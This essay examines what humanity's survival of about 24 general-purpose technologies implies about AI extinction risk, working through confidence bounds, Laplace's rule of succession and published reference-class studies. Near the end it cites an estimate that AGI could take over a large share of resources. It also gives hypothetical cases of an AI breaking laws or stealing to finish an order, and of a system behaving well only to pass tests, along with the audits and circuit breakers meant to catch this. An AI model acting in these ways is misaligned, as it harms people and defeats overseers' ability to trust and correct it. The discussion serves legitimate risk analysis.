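# What two dozen general-purpose technologies without human extinction imply about the risk from AI

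## The published lists of general-purpose technologies and the count of about 24

About 24 technologies, from the domestication of plants some eleven thousand years ago to biotechnology, have remade whole economies, and none has ended humanity. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because people use them in nearly every part of the economy, and many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them. Some AI researchers think AI could also kill every human being, and a few of them consider that likely. The history of earlier technologies is one of the few bodies of evidence for or against that view.

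Two standard statistical rules, applied to 24 general-purpose technologies and no extinctions, give an upper bound of about 12 percent on the risk of extinction per technology and an estimate of about 4 percent. People disagree over whether these figures are comforting, alarming or irrelevant to AI. Both figures depend on the count of 24, which comes from a single book on economic growth and is less certain than it looks. Other economists name four such technologies, or six, and the three who compiled the list of 24 have since described further technologies that would qualify.

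### Reference classes and base rates

An insurer pricing a policy for a nineteen-year-old driver knows almost nothing about him, so she looks at other drivers. Suppose 5 percent of the drivers she insured last year made a claim. All the drivers she insured are her *reference class*, the past cases she compares the new one to, and 5 percent is the *base rate*, the frequency of the outcome in that class. She could also look only at drivers under 25, where the rate might be 15 percent, or only at drivers under 25 who live in his town and own his model of car, of whom she may have insured nine. The narrowest class resembles him most but gives her the least evidence, because nine bad drivers can easily go a year without an accident.

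The same reasoning applies to AI. The reference class is general-purpose technologies, the outcome is human extinction, and the base rate so far is zero. Any other class of human technologies would also have a base rate of zero, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. The only number in the record that can vary is therefore the number of cases, *n*. The record's value as evidence depends on how many technologies really belong on the list, and on whether they are similar enough to one another, and to AI, to form one class.

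### The definition and the list

The term goes back to Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They suggested that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth. The list of 24 is the work of Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, in *Economic Transformations* (2005), a long book on how the West became rich. For them a general-purpose technology meets four criteria:

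- it is a single technology that one can recognise as such;
- it starts with much room for improvement and comes into wide use across the economy;
- it has many different uses;
- it creates many spillovers, meaning that it changes what people can do with other technologies and in other industries.

Electricity is perhaps the easiest case. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a review that Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey finished in 2017, describes how it changed the factory floor. Steam-powered factories ran their machines off one central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once every machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order in which the work passed through them, which helped prepare the way for Ford's assembly line. By "technology" the three economists strictly mean the knowledge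 of how to do something, in this case how to generate and distribute current, so the dynamo, the transformer and the transmission line do not get their own entries.

The 24 technologies, with rough dates, are these:

| | Technology | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| 2 | Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| 3 | Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
| 4 | Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
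| 5 | Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| 6 | Bronze | 2800 BC |
| 7 | Iron | 1200 BC |
| 8 | Water wheel | early Middle Ages |
| 9 | Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
| 10 | Printing | 16th century |
| 11 | Factory system | late 18th century |
| 12 | Steam engine | late 18th century |
| 13 | Railways | mid 19th century |
| 14 | Iron steamship | mid 19th century |
| 15 | Internal combustion engine | late 19th century |
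| 16 | Electricity | late 19th century |
| 17 | Automobile | 20th century |
| 18 | Airplane | 20th century |
| 19 | Mass production | 20th century |
| 20 | Computer | 20th century |
| 21 | Lean production | 20th century |
| 22 | Internet | 20th century |
| 23 | Biotechnology | 20th century |
| 24 | Nanotechnology | 21st century |

Fourteen of the 24 date from the last 250 years. Lipsey and his co-authors also discuss five much older inventions on which the others rely (spoken language, clothing, the mastery of fire, coil pottery and sharp-edged tools), but they leave these out of the count. Versions of the table that circulate online often have 26 rows, because later editors have added money and AI. Including money would make little difference, since 25 cases provide about as much evidence as 24. AI has to be left out, even if it is a general-purpose technology (which some people dispute),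 because the record is supposed to help predict whether we will survive AI, and counting it as a survival would assume the answer.

Not every remaining entry is a completed case either. A case counts as complete if the technology has matured and spread through the economy and humanity has survived. Twenty-two entries, from plants to the Internet, meet this test with little dispute. Biotechnology and nanotechnology are less clear. Bekar and his co-authors still called both "emerging" more than a decade after the book, and nanotechnology seems to have been listed more for its promise than for any effect it had yet had on the economy. A strict count is therefore 22, and including biotechnology makes it 23.

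Even the histories of the 22 are only partly complete. Bekar and colleagues stress that general-purpose technologies seldom have a clear beginning or end. The electronic computer became one sometime between 1950 and 1990, but the exact date is debatable. The three-masted ship has almost disappeared and the Victorian steam engine survives only in niches, while electricity still makes new inventions possible. People still use and develop the airplane and the computer, and these could do more harm in the future than they have so far. The record shows only that humanity has survived these technologies up to now, over ten thousand years for some and a few decades for others.

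### Shorter lists and longer ones

Other published lists are mostly much shorter. In the summary of *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg named four technologies, as illustrations rather than a full list: the steam engine and the electric motor from the past, and semiconductors and computers from their own time. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a US government report on science and engineering, lists seven: steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering (which is not on the list of 24), semiconductors, digital technology and the Internet.

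Some economists would, on principle, count even fewer. Uwe Cantner and Simone Vannuccini, quoted by Bekar and colleagues, described a split in the field between those who accept a wide range of technologies and those who recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, with more hesitation, information technology. The stricter group reserves the term for rare upheavals and would class most of the 24 as merely important inventions.

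*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), by Vernon Ruttan, examines how military spending shaped technology in the United States. Ruttan picked out six general-purpose technologies: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear energy, computers and semiconductors, the Internet, and the space industries. He thought that commercial technology would have developed without the military, except for nuclear power. Because he chose the six while studying military spending, it is unsurprising that they include a technology with an obvious capacity for mass killing. His list is arguably better suited than the list of 24 to a question about danger.

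Many readers outside economics will have met the number 24 in *The Coming Wave* (2023), a bestseller by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. It describes the history of technology as a series of waves, in each of which a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology spreads worldwide. According to Brad Worley's review in *Æther*, a US Air Force journal, Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, counts 24 general-purpose technologies to date and a 25th in progress. His figure is almost certainly the one from 2005, but he uses it to argue that technologies of this kind spread everywhere and that attempts to hold them back have largely failed. The outcome he counts is diffusion, which has a base rate close to 100 percent. In the opening chapter, Suleyman attributes the argument from survival to other people, who find the worry overblown and think humanity's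 record is "so far, so good".

Suleyman's version also shows how easily the list of 24 can change. In Worley's account, the waves begin with fire, which the 2005 list leaves out. Suleyman and Bhaskar centre the coming wave on AI and synthetic biology, the design and redesign of living organisms. But biotechnology is already entry 23. Anyone who agrees with them that the worst dangers of biotechnology lie ahead should hesitate to count it now as a technology humanity has survived.

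The length of the list matters a great deal to the argument. Surviving 24 general-purpose technologies is some evidence against the claim that such technologies are very dangerous, but surviving four would be hardly any, because humanity would often survive four even if each carried a high risk of extinction.

### Whether the list is principled

When the book came out, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included ships but not the screw, which is used in almost any mechanical construction. He also asked why, if the engine and the wheel qualify, the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever do not. He suspected a confusion between two kinds of generality. Electric power is an input into countless other goods, whereas a printing press makes a single kind of product that has many uses. He also doubted that "factory production" was definite enough to be a technique. That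 doubt applies to all three of the 24 entries that are ways of organising work (the factory system, mass production and lean production). Still, Mokyr thought such squabbles inevitable and agreed with Lipsey and his co-authors that the definitions mattered less than how they were used.

In the 2017 review, which is partly a reply to such critics, Bekar and colleagues replace the four criteria with six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops together with the technologies that support it, makes many new ones possible, and usually helps to transform society and politics. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide array of applications, and begins in a crude form. Most technologies that fail to qualify do so because they have close substitutes. The economic historian Alexander Field had complained that the concept might include the felt-tipped pen, and Bekar and colleagues answer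 that the pen has plenty of close substitutes while electricity has none.

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, drop the requirement about substitutes. They object that almost every accepted general-purpose technology has substitutes, even if inferior ones, and note that gas and electricity companies competed hard for household customers in the 1930s. Without the requirement, the felt-tipped pen probably still doesn't qualify, but it has to be excluded for another reason, such as its small effect on other technologies.

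Bekar and colleagues concede that the line between a general-purpose technology and a merely important one is "a matter of degree", and that there will always be near misses. They also make it much easier to add a technology to the list than to remove one. They argue that documenting the six characteristics proves that a technology qualifies, but that failing to find them usually proves nothing, since later research may do so. They use this argument against Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, who concluded from patent citations that electricity was no more general than other fields of invention. They may be right about electricity, since patents for radios and washing machines rarely mention that the device needs current. But a list compiled this way tends to grow. Lasers have all six characteristics, and Bekar and colleagues describe robotisation as another general-purpose technology on its way,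 but neither is among the 24.

The entries also overlap, which I suspect is a worse problem for the argument about extinction. Bronze and iron depend on smelting. The railway and the iron steamship used the steam engine, the automobile and the early airplane used the internal combustion engine, and the Internet connects computers. Bekar and colleagues want a long list because they want to study how such technologies interact, but counting survivals requires separate cases. Merging the related entries, including the three ways of organising a factory, reduces the 24 to 15. No economist has proposed exactly this list, but I can't see what would be wrong with using it to count survivals.

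Field also asked whether steam, electricity and information technology have enough history in common to belong in one category. Bekar and colleagues reply that economists group firms as monopolies or oligopolies, despite the many differences within each group, because the grouping helps to explain how firms behave. They argue that the category of general-purpose technologies is likewise justified by its usefulness in models of growth. This seems a fair defence of growth theory, but it doesn't support the idea that the technologies are similarly dangerous, and nobody in the debate over the list was trying to show that they are.

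### A list made to study growth

*Economic Transformations* is about the growth that raised Western living standards, and it selects technologies by their uses, improvement and spillovers. Their capacity to kill people played no part, so they were not picked because they turned out to be safe. But the same criteria also admit the wheel, writing and lean production. It is hard even to imagine how these could cause human extinction, so our having survived them is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

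Nuclear fission, which many people would name first if asked for a dangerous technology, is not among the 24. Only human extinction is counted as the outcome here, so the three-masted ship counts as a survival, even though it made possible the European colonisation of the Americas and carried enslaved people there from West Africa.

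## How zero extinctions in 24 cases gives 12 percent and 4 percent

If only human extinction counts as an event, the record has 24 cases and no events. Dividing zero by 24 gives a risk of zero, which is a poor estimate because 24 cases without extinction don't show that it is impossible. Statisticians have two standard rules for records like this. The rule of three gives the highest risk per technology that the record does not exclude at a chosen confidence level. The rule of succession estimates the probability that the next technology causes extinction. The figures of 12 and 4 percent are simple calculations rather than published findings, as no published work appears to apply both rules to the list of 24 general-purpose technologies.

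### The rule of three

Doctors often have to judge the risk of something that has not yet happened, such as a complication that a surgeon has never caused. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) gave them a rule of thumb: if none of *n* patients had the complication, one can be 95 percent confident that its risk is at most 3/*n*.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example about contrast agents, the substances that make organs show up on a scan. In it, the agent radiologists normally use causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients are too few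 to show whether the new agent is much safer than the old one or much more dangerous.

To apply the rule to technologies, let *p* be the probability that a general-purpose technology causes extinction, and suppose for now that it is the same for all of them. The chance of surviving one technology is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance of surviving all 24 is (1 − *p*)²⁴. If the risk were 1 percent per technology, humanity would have had a 79 percent chance of surviving all 24. At 20 percent, the chance would have been about 1 in 200, and at 50 percent, about 1 in 17 million.

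The higher the supposed risk, then, the more surprising it is that anyone is here to discuss it. The rule of three excludes every risk that would have made the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest risk that remains is the solution of

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

The 24th root of 0.05 is 0.883, so *p* is 0.117. This is the exact bound, 11.7 percent.

The shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides instead:

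24 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Replacing it with −*p* and rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives 24*p* = 3, so *p* = 3/24, or 12.5 percent. For *n* cases, the same steps give 3/*n*. Both simplifications raise the answer, so the shortcut always slightly overstates the exact bound.

The shortcut overstates more when *n* is smaller. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it only when *n* is above 30, but the error at 24 is still small. For 20 cases, they give 15 percent from the shortcut and 14 percent from the exact formula. For 24, the gap is less than one percentage point, and "about 12 percent" fairly describes either result. Still, there is no reason to prefer the shortcut with so few cases.

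Eypasch and his co-authors, surgeons in Cologne, worried that colleagues were too confident in their own safety records. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to a series of about 25 patients, close to the 24 general-purpose technologies on the list. The surgeons thought that hardly anything can be learned about an operation's safety from a small series, and they called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single series.

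### What the 12 percent means

Twelve percent is the highest risk per technology that the record doesn't rule out, and the calculation doesn't show that it is a likely value. Risks of 11 percent, one in a million and zero are all compatible with 24 survivals. Zero fits the data best, because it would have made the clean record certain.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, make the same point about a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After 100 patients and no cardiac arrests, the upper bound is 3 percent. The real risk could be zero or very close to it, but with a risk of 3 percent, there would still be no cardiac arrests in 100 patients one time in twenty.

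The choice of one in twenty is a convention. At 90 percent confidence, the bound from the 24 technologies would be 9.1 percent, and at 99 percent it would be 17.5 percent. Even at 95 percent, researchers who report an interval with two ends usually allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each, which would put the upper end at 14.2 percent. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among popular methods that do not use a prior, only the exact one-sided limit calculated above gives 3/*n*. The bound therefore depends too much on convention to show that history rules out a risk of 13 percent but not one of 11 percent.

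"95 percent confidence" means that if people applied the exact method to many records of this kind, the bound would be at or above the true risk at least 95 percent of the time. It is often misread as a 95 percent probability that the risk lies below 11.7 percent. That probability also depends on what one believed about the risk before seeing the record.

Suppose a woman is 99 percent sure, before looking at the record, that each such technology carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and gives the other 1 percent to there being no risk. The clean record is about 200 times less likely if the risk is 20 percent than if there is none, so it should change her opinion a lot. But she should still think there is about a 32 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent, and a 20 percent risk is well above the bound. Her starting opinion is strange, and the example is meant only to show that you can't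 get a probability from the bound without a starting opinion.

### The rule of succession

The rule of succession does start from an opinion. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace arrived at it in the 1770s and later explained it without symbols in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He led up to it with an urn that contains two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The problem is to find the chance that a third draw will also be white.

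Either both balls are white or only one is, and Laplace treated the two possibilities as equally likely at first. Two white draws were certain if both balls are white, and had a probability of ¼ if only one is. So the first possibility is now four times as likely as the second, which makes their probabilities ⅘ and ⅕. The next draw is certain to be white in the first case and has an even chance in the second, so the probability of drawing white again is ⅘ + (⅕ × ½), or 9/10.

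For the technologies there are more than two possibilities, because the risk could be any number from zero to one. Laplace proposed that someone who does not know the probability of an event may suppose it equal to any of these values. In modern terms this is a uniform prior: before looking at the record, one treats a risk between 0 and 1 percent as exactly as likely as a risk between 70 and 71 percent. The rest works as it did with the urn. Each possible value of *p* gets a weight according to how likely it made the record, which is (1 − *p*)²⁴, and the probability of extinction from the next technology is the weighted average of *p*:

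∫ *p*(1 − *p*)²⁴ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)²⁴ d*p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The second integral equals 1/25. The first equals 1/25 − 1/26, which is 1/650. Dividing 1/650 by 1/25 gives 1/26, or 3.8 percent.

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989), a history of the formula, gives the general version. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* trials, the probability that it happens on the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule in effect adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. With no extinctions in 24 cases, the probability is 1/26, or about 4 percent.

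Before any real cases are counted, the rule uses only the two imaginary ones, so its estimate of the chance that farming, the first technology, would kill everyone is 50 percent. After humanity survives farming, the estimate falls to one in three for the next technology on the list, and then to one in four for the one after that. Multiplying the corresponding chances of survival, ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on up to 24/25, gives 1/25. Under the rule, then, the probability of surviving all 24 technologies was only 4 percent. Some of the 3.8 percent risk that remains today therefore comes from the 50 percent starting estimate rather than from the historical record.

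Laplace knew that the rule suits only a person who knows nothing but the count. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he put the beginning of history five thousand years back, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. According to Zabell, this may have drawn more ridicule than anything else he wrote. The critics tended to overlook his next sentence, where he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. People also understand a good deal about wheels and printing presses, and nobody who does would put the chance of extinction from the printing press anywhere near 1 in 26.

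The figure of 1/26 would be the same whether history is going to contain 40 general-purpose technologies or 4,000. Laplace's calculation treats technologies as an endless series of trials, though there will presumably be only so many of them. The philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the limited case in 1918, using balls drawn from an urn without replacement, and Zabell describes several people who had done so before him, the first in 1799. If every possible proportion of black and white balls is equally likely at the start, the answer is the same as Laplace's, however many balls the urn holds.

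### Other priors, other estimates

The estimate depends on the prior, and statisticians have never agreed on which prior represents ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, a well-known alternative to the uniform prior, puts more weight near zero and near one. It is equivalent to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record, which makes the estimate 0.5/25, or 2 percent, about half of Laplace's figure. For records without events, Quigley and colleagues use the formula 2/(5*n*), which they chose to minimize the largest expected error. For 24 technologies it gives 1.7 percent.

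Those estimates are fairly close together, but other priors give very different ones. The statistician Ronald Fisher complained in 1956 that a prior which is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another, as Agresti recounts in a lecture on the history of these methods. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the risk might treat a risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 as just as likely as a risk between 10 and 100 percent, and likewise for each power of ten in between. This is also a way to represent ignorance, and arguably a more natural one for rare disasters. The initial estimate would be about 7 percent, and after 24 technologies without extinction it would fall to 0.4 percent, a tenth of Laplace's figure.

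None of these people allows for the possibility that general-purpose technologies cannot cause extinction. A uniform prior spreads belief over a continuous range, so a risk of exactly zero gets no probability, and no number of survivals can change that. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession (2023)* discusses this as an old puzzle about Laplace's formula. After *n* cases that all went the same way, the formula gives only an even chance that the next *n* + 1 will too. For the technologies, that means an even chance of surviving the next 25. Many scholars, including Laplace, saw early on that the formula does not fit cases where background knowledge suggests a pattern might hold without exception.

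The obvious fix is to give some prior probability to there being no risk at all. Someone who gives it one half, and spreads the other half uniformly across all possible levels of risk, as Laplace did, will be 96 percent sure after the 24 cases that the risk is zero. Her estimate of the risk from the next technology is 1/676, or about 0.15 percent, which is 26 times lower than Laplace's estimate from the same cases.

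Winkler and colleagues conclude that records without events should be analysed with informed priors, which are based on what else is known about the risk. The supposedly neutral priors differ too much from one another to count as neutral, and a uniform one puts half its weight on risks above 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe of a new contrast agent. With a prior centred on the known risk of the old agent, the data from the 167 patients lower the estimate for the new one to 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is below 0.11 percent, compared with an upper limit of 1.8 percent from the rule of three.

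This seems right to me as statistics, but it is harder to apply to technologies than to drugs. Radiologists had an older drug with recorded reactions, but we have no older set of technologies with a known extinction rate. An informed prior would therefore have to come from arguments about how a particular technology could kill everyone, and people who disagree about AI disagree about those arguments.

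Tuyl and colleagues instead favour the uniform prior over other neutral priors, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. For 24 technologies, a person with a uniform prior should be 95 percent sure that the risk is below 11.3 percent, very close to the confidence bound of 11.7 percent. This probably explains why so many people can read confidence as probability without much error. With the Jeffreys prior, the figure is 7.6 percent.

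### Using a bound as an estimate

Using the bound as the more cautious figure, because it is higher than the estimate, can mislead. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case that first drew them to the subject, that of James Smith's newborn daughter Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely it was that her result was a false alarm.

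By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, the probability that Casey was ill is just under 2 percent. Using an estimate of the rate instead, 1 in 14,000, the probability is about 5 percent. The seemingly cautious bound would have made the disease look about a third as likely as it was, because it is the highest rate consistent with the data, and a higher rate of false alarms makes any particular alarm weaker evidence of illness.

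With technologies, the error usually runs the other way. Quigley and colleagues warn that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose someone wants to know the chance that at least one of the next five general-purpose technologies will cause extinction. If they take 11.7 percent as the risk of each, they get 46 percent. The rule of succession gives 17 percent, because it averages over all the possible risks instead of assuming the worst one each time. The 17 percent is an estimate of the chance they wanted to know, though it depends on a prior that few people would defend for this purpose.

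### How the figures depend on the number of cases

The other input is the number of cases. In the table below, three cases represent the strictest view among economists, six represent Ruttan's list, 15 represent the list of 24 with related entries merged, and 23 represent the full list without nanotechnology. The last row is hypothetical.

| Cases without an extinction | Exact 95 percent bound | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior |
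|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 39% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 18% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 23 | 12.2% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Whether nanotechnology counts makes almost no difference, but merging the related entries raises the bound from about 12 to 18 percent. On the strictest view of which technologies count, the record rules out hardly anything. The estimates are also higher for the shorter lists, even though those lists contain no extinctions either, because a shorter record moves the estimate less from the prior. Lengthening the list lowers the bound slowly, and it would take 299 technologies without an extinction to bring it below 1 percent.

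All these figures rest on three assumptions. The first is that the cases are independent, so that if the risk were known, surviving one technology would tell us nothing more about the chance of surviving another. The second is that a single probability applies to all of them. The third is that the outcomes are final, so that no technology on the list can still cause human extinction. For the rule of succession, exchangeability can replace the first two assumptions. It means that shuffling the cases, including the next one, would not change what we expect of any of them. Laplace wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, the past can shed no light on the future. Smaller differences between cases also matter. If twelve of the 24 technologies could never have killed everyone, however people used them, only the other twelve count as tests, and the bound for those is 22 percent rather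 than 12.

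## The case that the record makes high estimates of AI extinction risk implausible

People who distrust high estimates of AI extinction risk can point out that humanity has adopted about two dozen general-purpose technologies without going extinct. Anyone who thinks the next one will probably kill everybody is therefore predicting something that has never happened. A more careful version of the argument is that forecasters should start from the base rate and move away from it only as far as evidence about AI in particular requires.

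In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff cites research on forecasting to defend starting with a base rate. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo held that forecasts based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than equally skilful forecasts built from the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner noted that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that starting this way often feels wrong, so we should not be surprised if it feels wrong for AI too.

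### How likely 24 survivals would be

The table gives the chance of surviving all 24 technologies if each carried the same risk. It also gives the chance for the 15 technologies that remain after merging related entries and for the six that Ruttan named.

| Risk per technology | Chance of surviving 24 | Chance of surviving 15 | Chance of surviving 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 86% | 94% |
| 5% | 29% | 46% | 74% |
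| 10% | 8% | 21% | 53% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18% |
| 50% | 6 in 100 million | 3 in 100,000 | 1.6% |

If each technology carried a 50 percent risk of extinction, half of all possible histories would end at the first one, the domestication of plants, and very few would get as far as ours, whereas a history like ours would be the normal outcome if the risk were 1 percent. Surviving the full list is nearly 800 times more probable at a 1 percent risk than at 25 percent. For Ruttan's list of six, the factor is only about five, though surviving even six technologies would be surprising at a 50 percent risk.

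### Why AI should be an exception

The obvious objection is that this calculation counts against the idea that every general-purpose technology carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, which no pessimist claims. A typical pessimist thinks that the wheel and the printing press carried no such risk and that AI carries a large one. She and someone who thinks AI is harmless would both say that humanity was almost certain to survive the first 24 technologies, so its survival doesn't show which of them is right.

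Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that pessimists treat AI as an exception to the pattern and should explain why. Suppose 24 drivers from one town have each gone a year without making a claim, and a colleague tells the insurer that a 25th has a 50 percent chance of crashing. He could be right despite the clean record, because he may know something about this driver. But the insurer will ask what he knows, and if he can say only that this driver is different, she will charge about what she charged the others.

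Anyone who gives a high estimate of extinction risk from AI needs to name something that AI has and the earlier technologies lacked, and give evidence that it makes extinction likely. Novelty alone isn't enough, because each of the 24 technologies was once new. Describing how AI could kill everyone isn't enough either, if people could have told equally convincing stories about earlier technologies that humanity survived.

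### Counting only the inventions that looked dangerous

Freitas-Groff's study is the closest published precedent for the calculation with 24 technologies. He was estimating the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. As one source of evidence, he went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. This answers part of the objection, because he left out inventions like the wheel and tried to count only those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared.

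He counted the threatening inventions in three ways. First, he counted each one separately. Second, he grouped them into fairly distinct categories, apparently so that an invention that merely replaced an earlier one would not count twice. Third, he worked out what share of emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening.

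To turn each count into a probability, Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which he writes as Beta(0.5, 0.5). After *n* survivals and no extinctions, it gives an estimate of

1/(2 + 2*n*)

His results for the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention are below. The numbers of cases are worked back from his formula.

| What he counted | Cases (approximate) | Estimate | 99 percent bound |
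|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Past technologies, extrapolated from emerging ones | 7 | 6.3% | 48.7% |

He calls the figures in the last column 99th percentiles, but he calculated them as 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), the exact form of the rule of three's bound with 1 percent in place of 5. They are therefore not percentiles of the distribution that produced the estimates. They are much higher than the estimates because seven or nine survivals rule out very little at 99 percent confidence.

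The weighted average of the three estimates is 3.9 percent, almost the same as the 3.8 percent that the rule of succession gives for 24 technologies. This is a coincidence. His prior gives lower estimates than Laplace's, but two of his three counts are much smaller than 24, which raises the average.

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the risk within ten years of an invention are slightly lower, from 0.5 to 5.9 percent. This is presumably because more inventions have been around for ten years than for fifty, which makes the record longer.

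He acknowledges that the study is a rough, non-academic exercise in which he sometimes plays "fast and loose" with the exact model, and he doesn't want anyone to take its figures as the final word. The estimate depends on a subjective judgment about which inventions would once have seemed threatening, and it varies tenfold across his own three answers. It also depends heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction. With Laplace's uniform prior, for example, the nine categories would give 9 percent instead of 5.

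If anything, he expects the estimates to be too high, because they start from even odds and use no other information. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. He notes that they leave out, for example, the fact that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. This is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but weaker evidence about inventions, most of which are recent.

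Counting only threatening inventions makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. With nine categories, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk rises from about 12 percent to 28 percent. If each category had carried a 50 percent risk, humanity would have had a 1 in 512 chance of surviving all nine. At 10 percent, the chance would have been 39 percent. The narrower record therefore counts against the view that technologies with a plausible extinction story are usually fatal, but it is little evidence against the view that they are fatal one time in ten.

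### What the other reference classes add

Freitas-Groff thought AGI most obviously belongs in the class of past inventions, but he gave that class far less weight in the study than two others. One is known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, whose estimated extinction risk averaged about 0.005 percent over 50 years. The other, which got the most weight, is animal species that had to live alongside a newly arrived, more capable species.

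The high estimates come from the animal comparison. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction. When he averaged over all eight species, the figure fell to about 6 percent. He wasn't sure this was fair, since the one species that caused the extinctions was also the most intelligent.

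Across all the classes, he arrived at starting probabilities of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. Their arithmetic mean was about 4 percent and their geometric mean about 0.03 percent. He concluded that the classes give some reason to think the risk is not in the middle or upper double digits. He thought such a high risk would be surprising, given how many earlier inventions would have looked very threatening beforehand. But he found risks in the single digits or low double digits perfectly consistent with the evidence, and rejected the idea that the danger is too far-fetched to take seriously.

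Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff admitted that there are many to choose from, but still found it useful to see which one an estimate depends on. In his study, only the fate of the megafauna gives a mid-to-high double-digit probability of extinction, so a pessimist who relies on reference classes has to argue that AI will be to humans roughly what humans were to the mammoth.

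His results are reassuring only about extinction. He estimated that AGI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's present resources, and was surprised that this kind of takeover looked so much more likely than everyone dying.

### AI as normal technology

Freitas-Groff's numbers show how often humanity has survived its inventions, but not why. An explanation would help the argument, because if the same causes apply to AI, we have a reason to expect the record to continue. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer one in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the Internet, as a technology that could transform the economy but that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

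Narayanan and Kapoor begin with how slowly general-purpose technologies spread. Someone has to turn an invention into products, and then firms have to reorganise around them. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they benefited much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread as well. They think its risks, like its benefits, come mainly from using it rather than developing it, so slow adoption would give people time to notice what goes wrong.

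Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no organisation would hand important decisions to a system that hadn't already behaved sensibly in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. If a system behaved well only to get through the tests, Narayanan and Kapoor would treat that as an engineering problem, to be handled with better detection and with safeguards outside the system. Many of these safeguards, such as audits, circuit breakers that stop a process automatically, and rules that give each program only the access it needs, are already standard in other fields.

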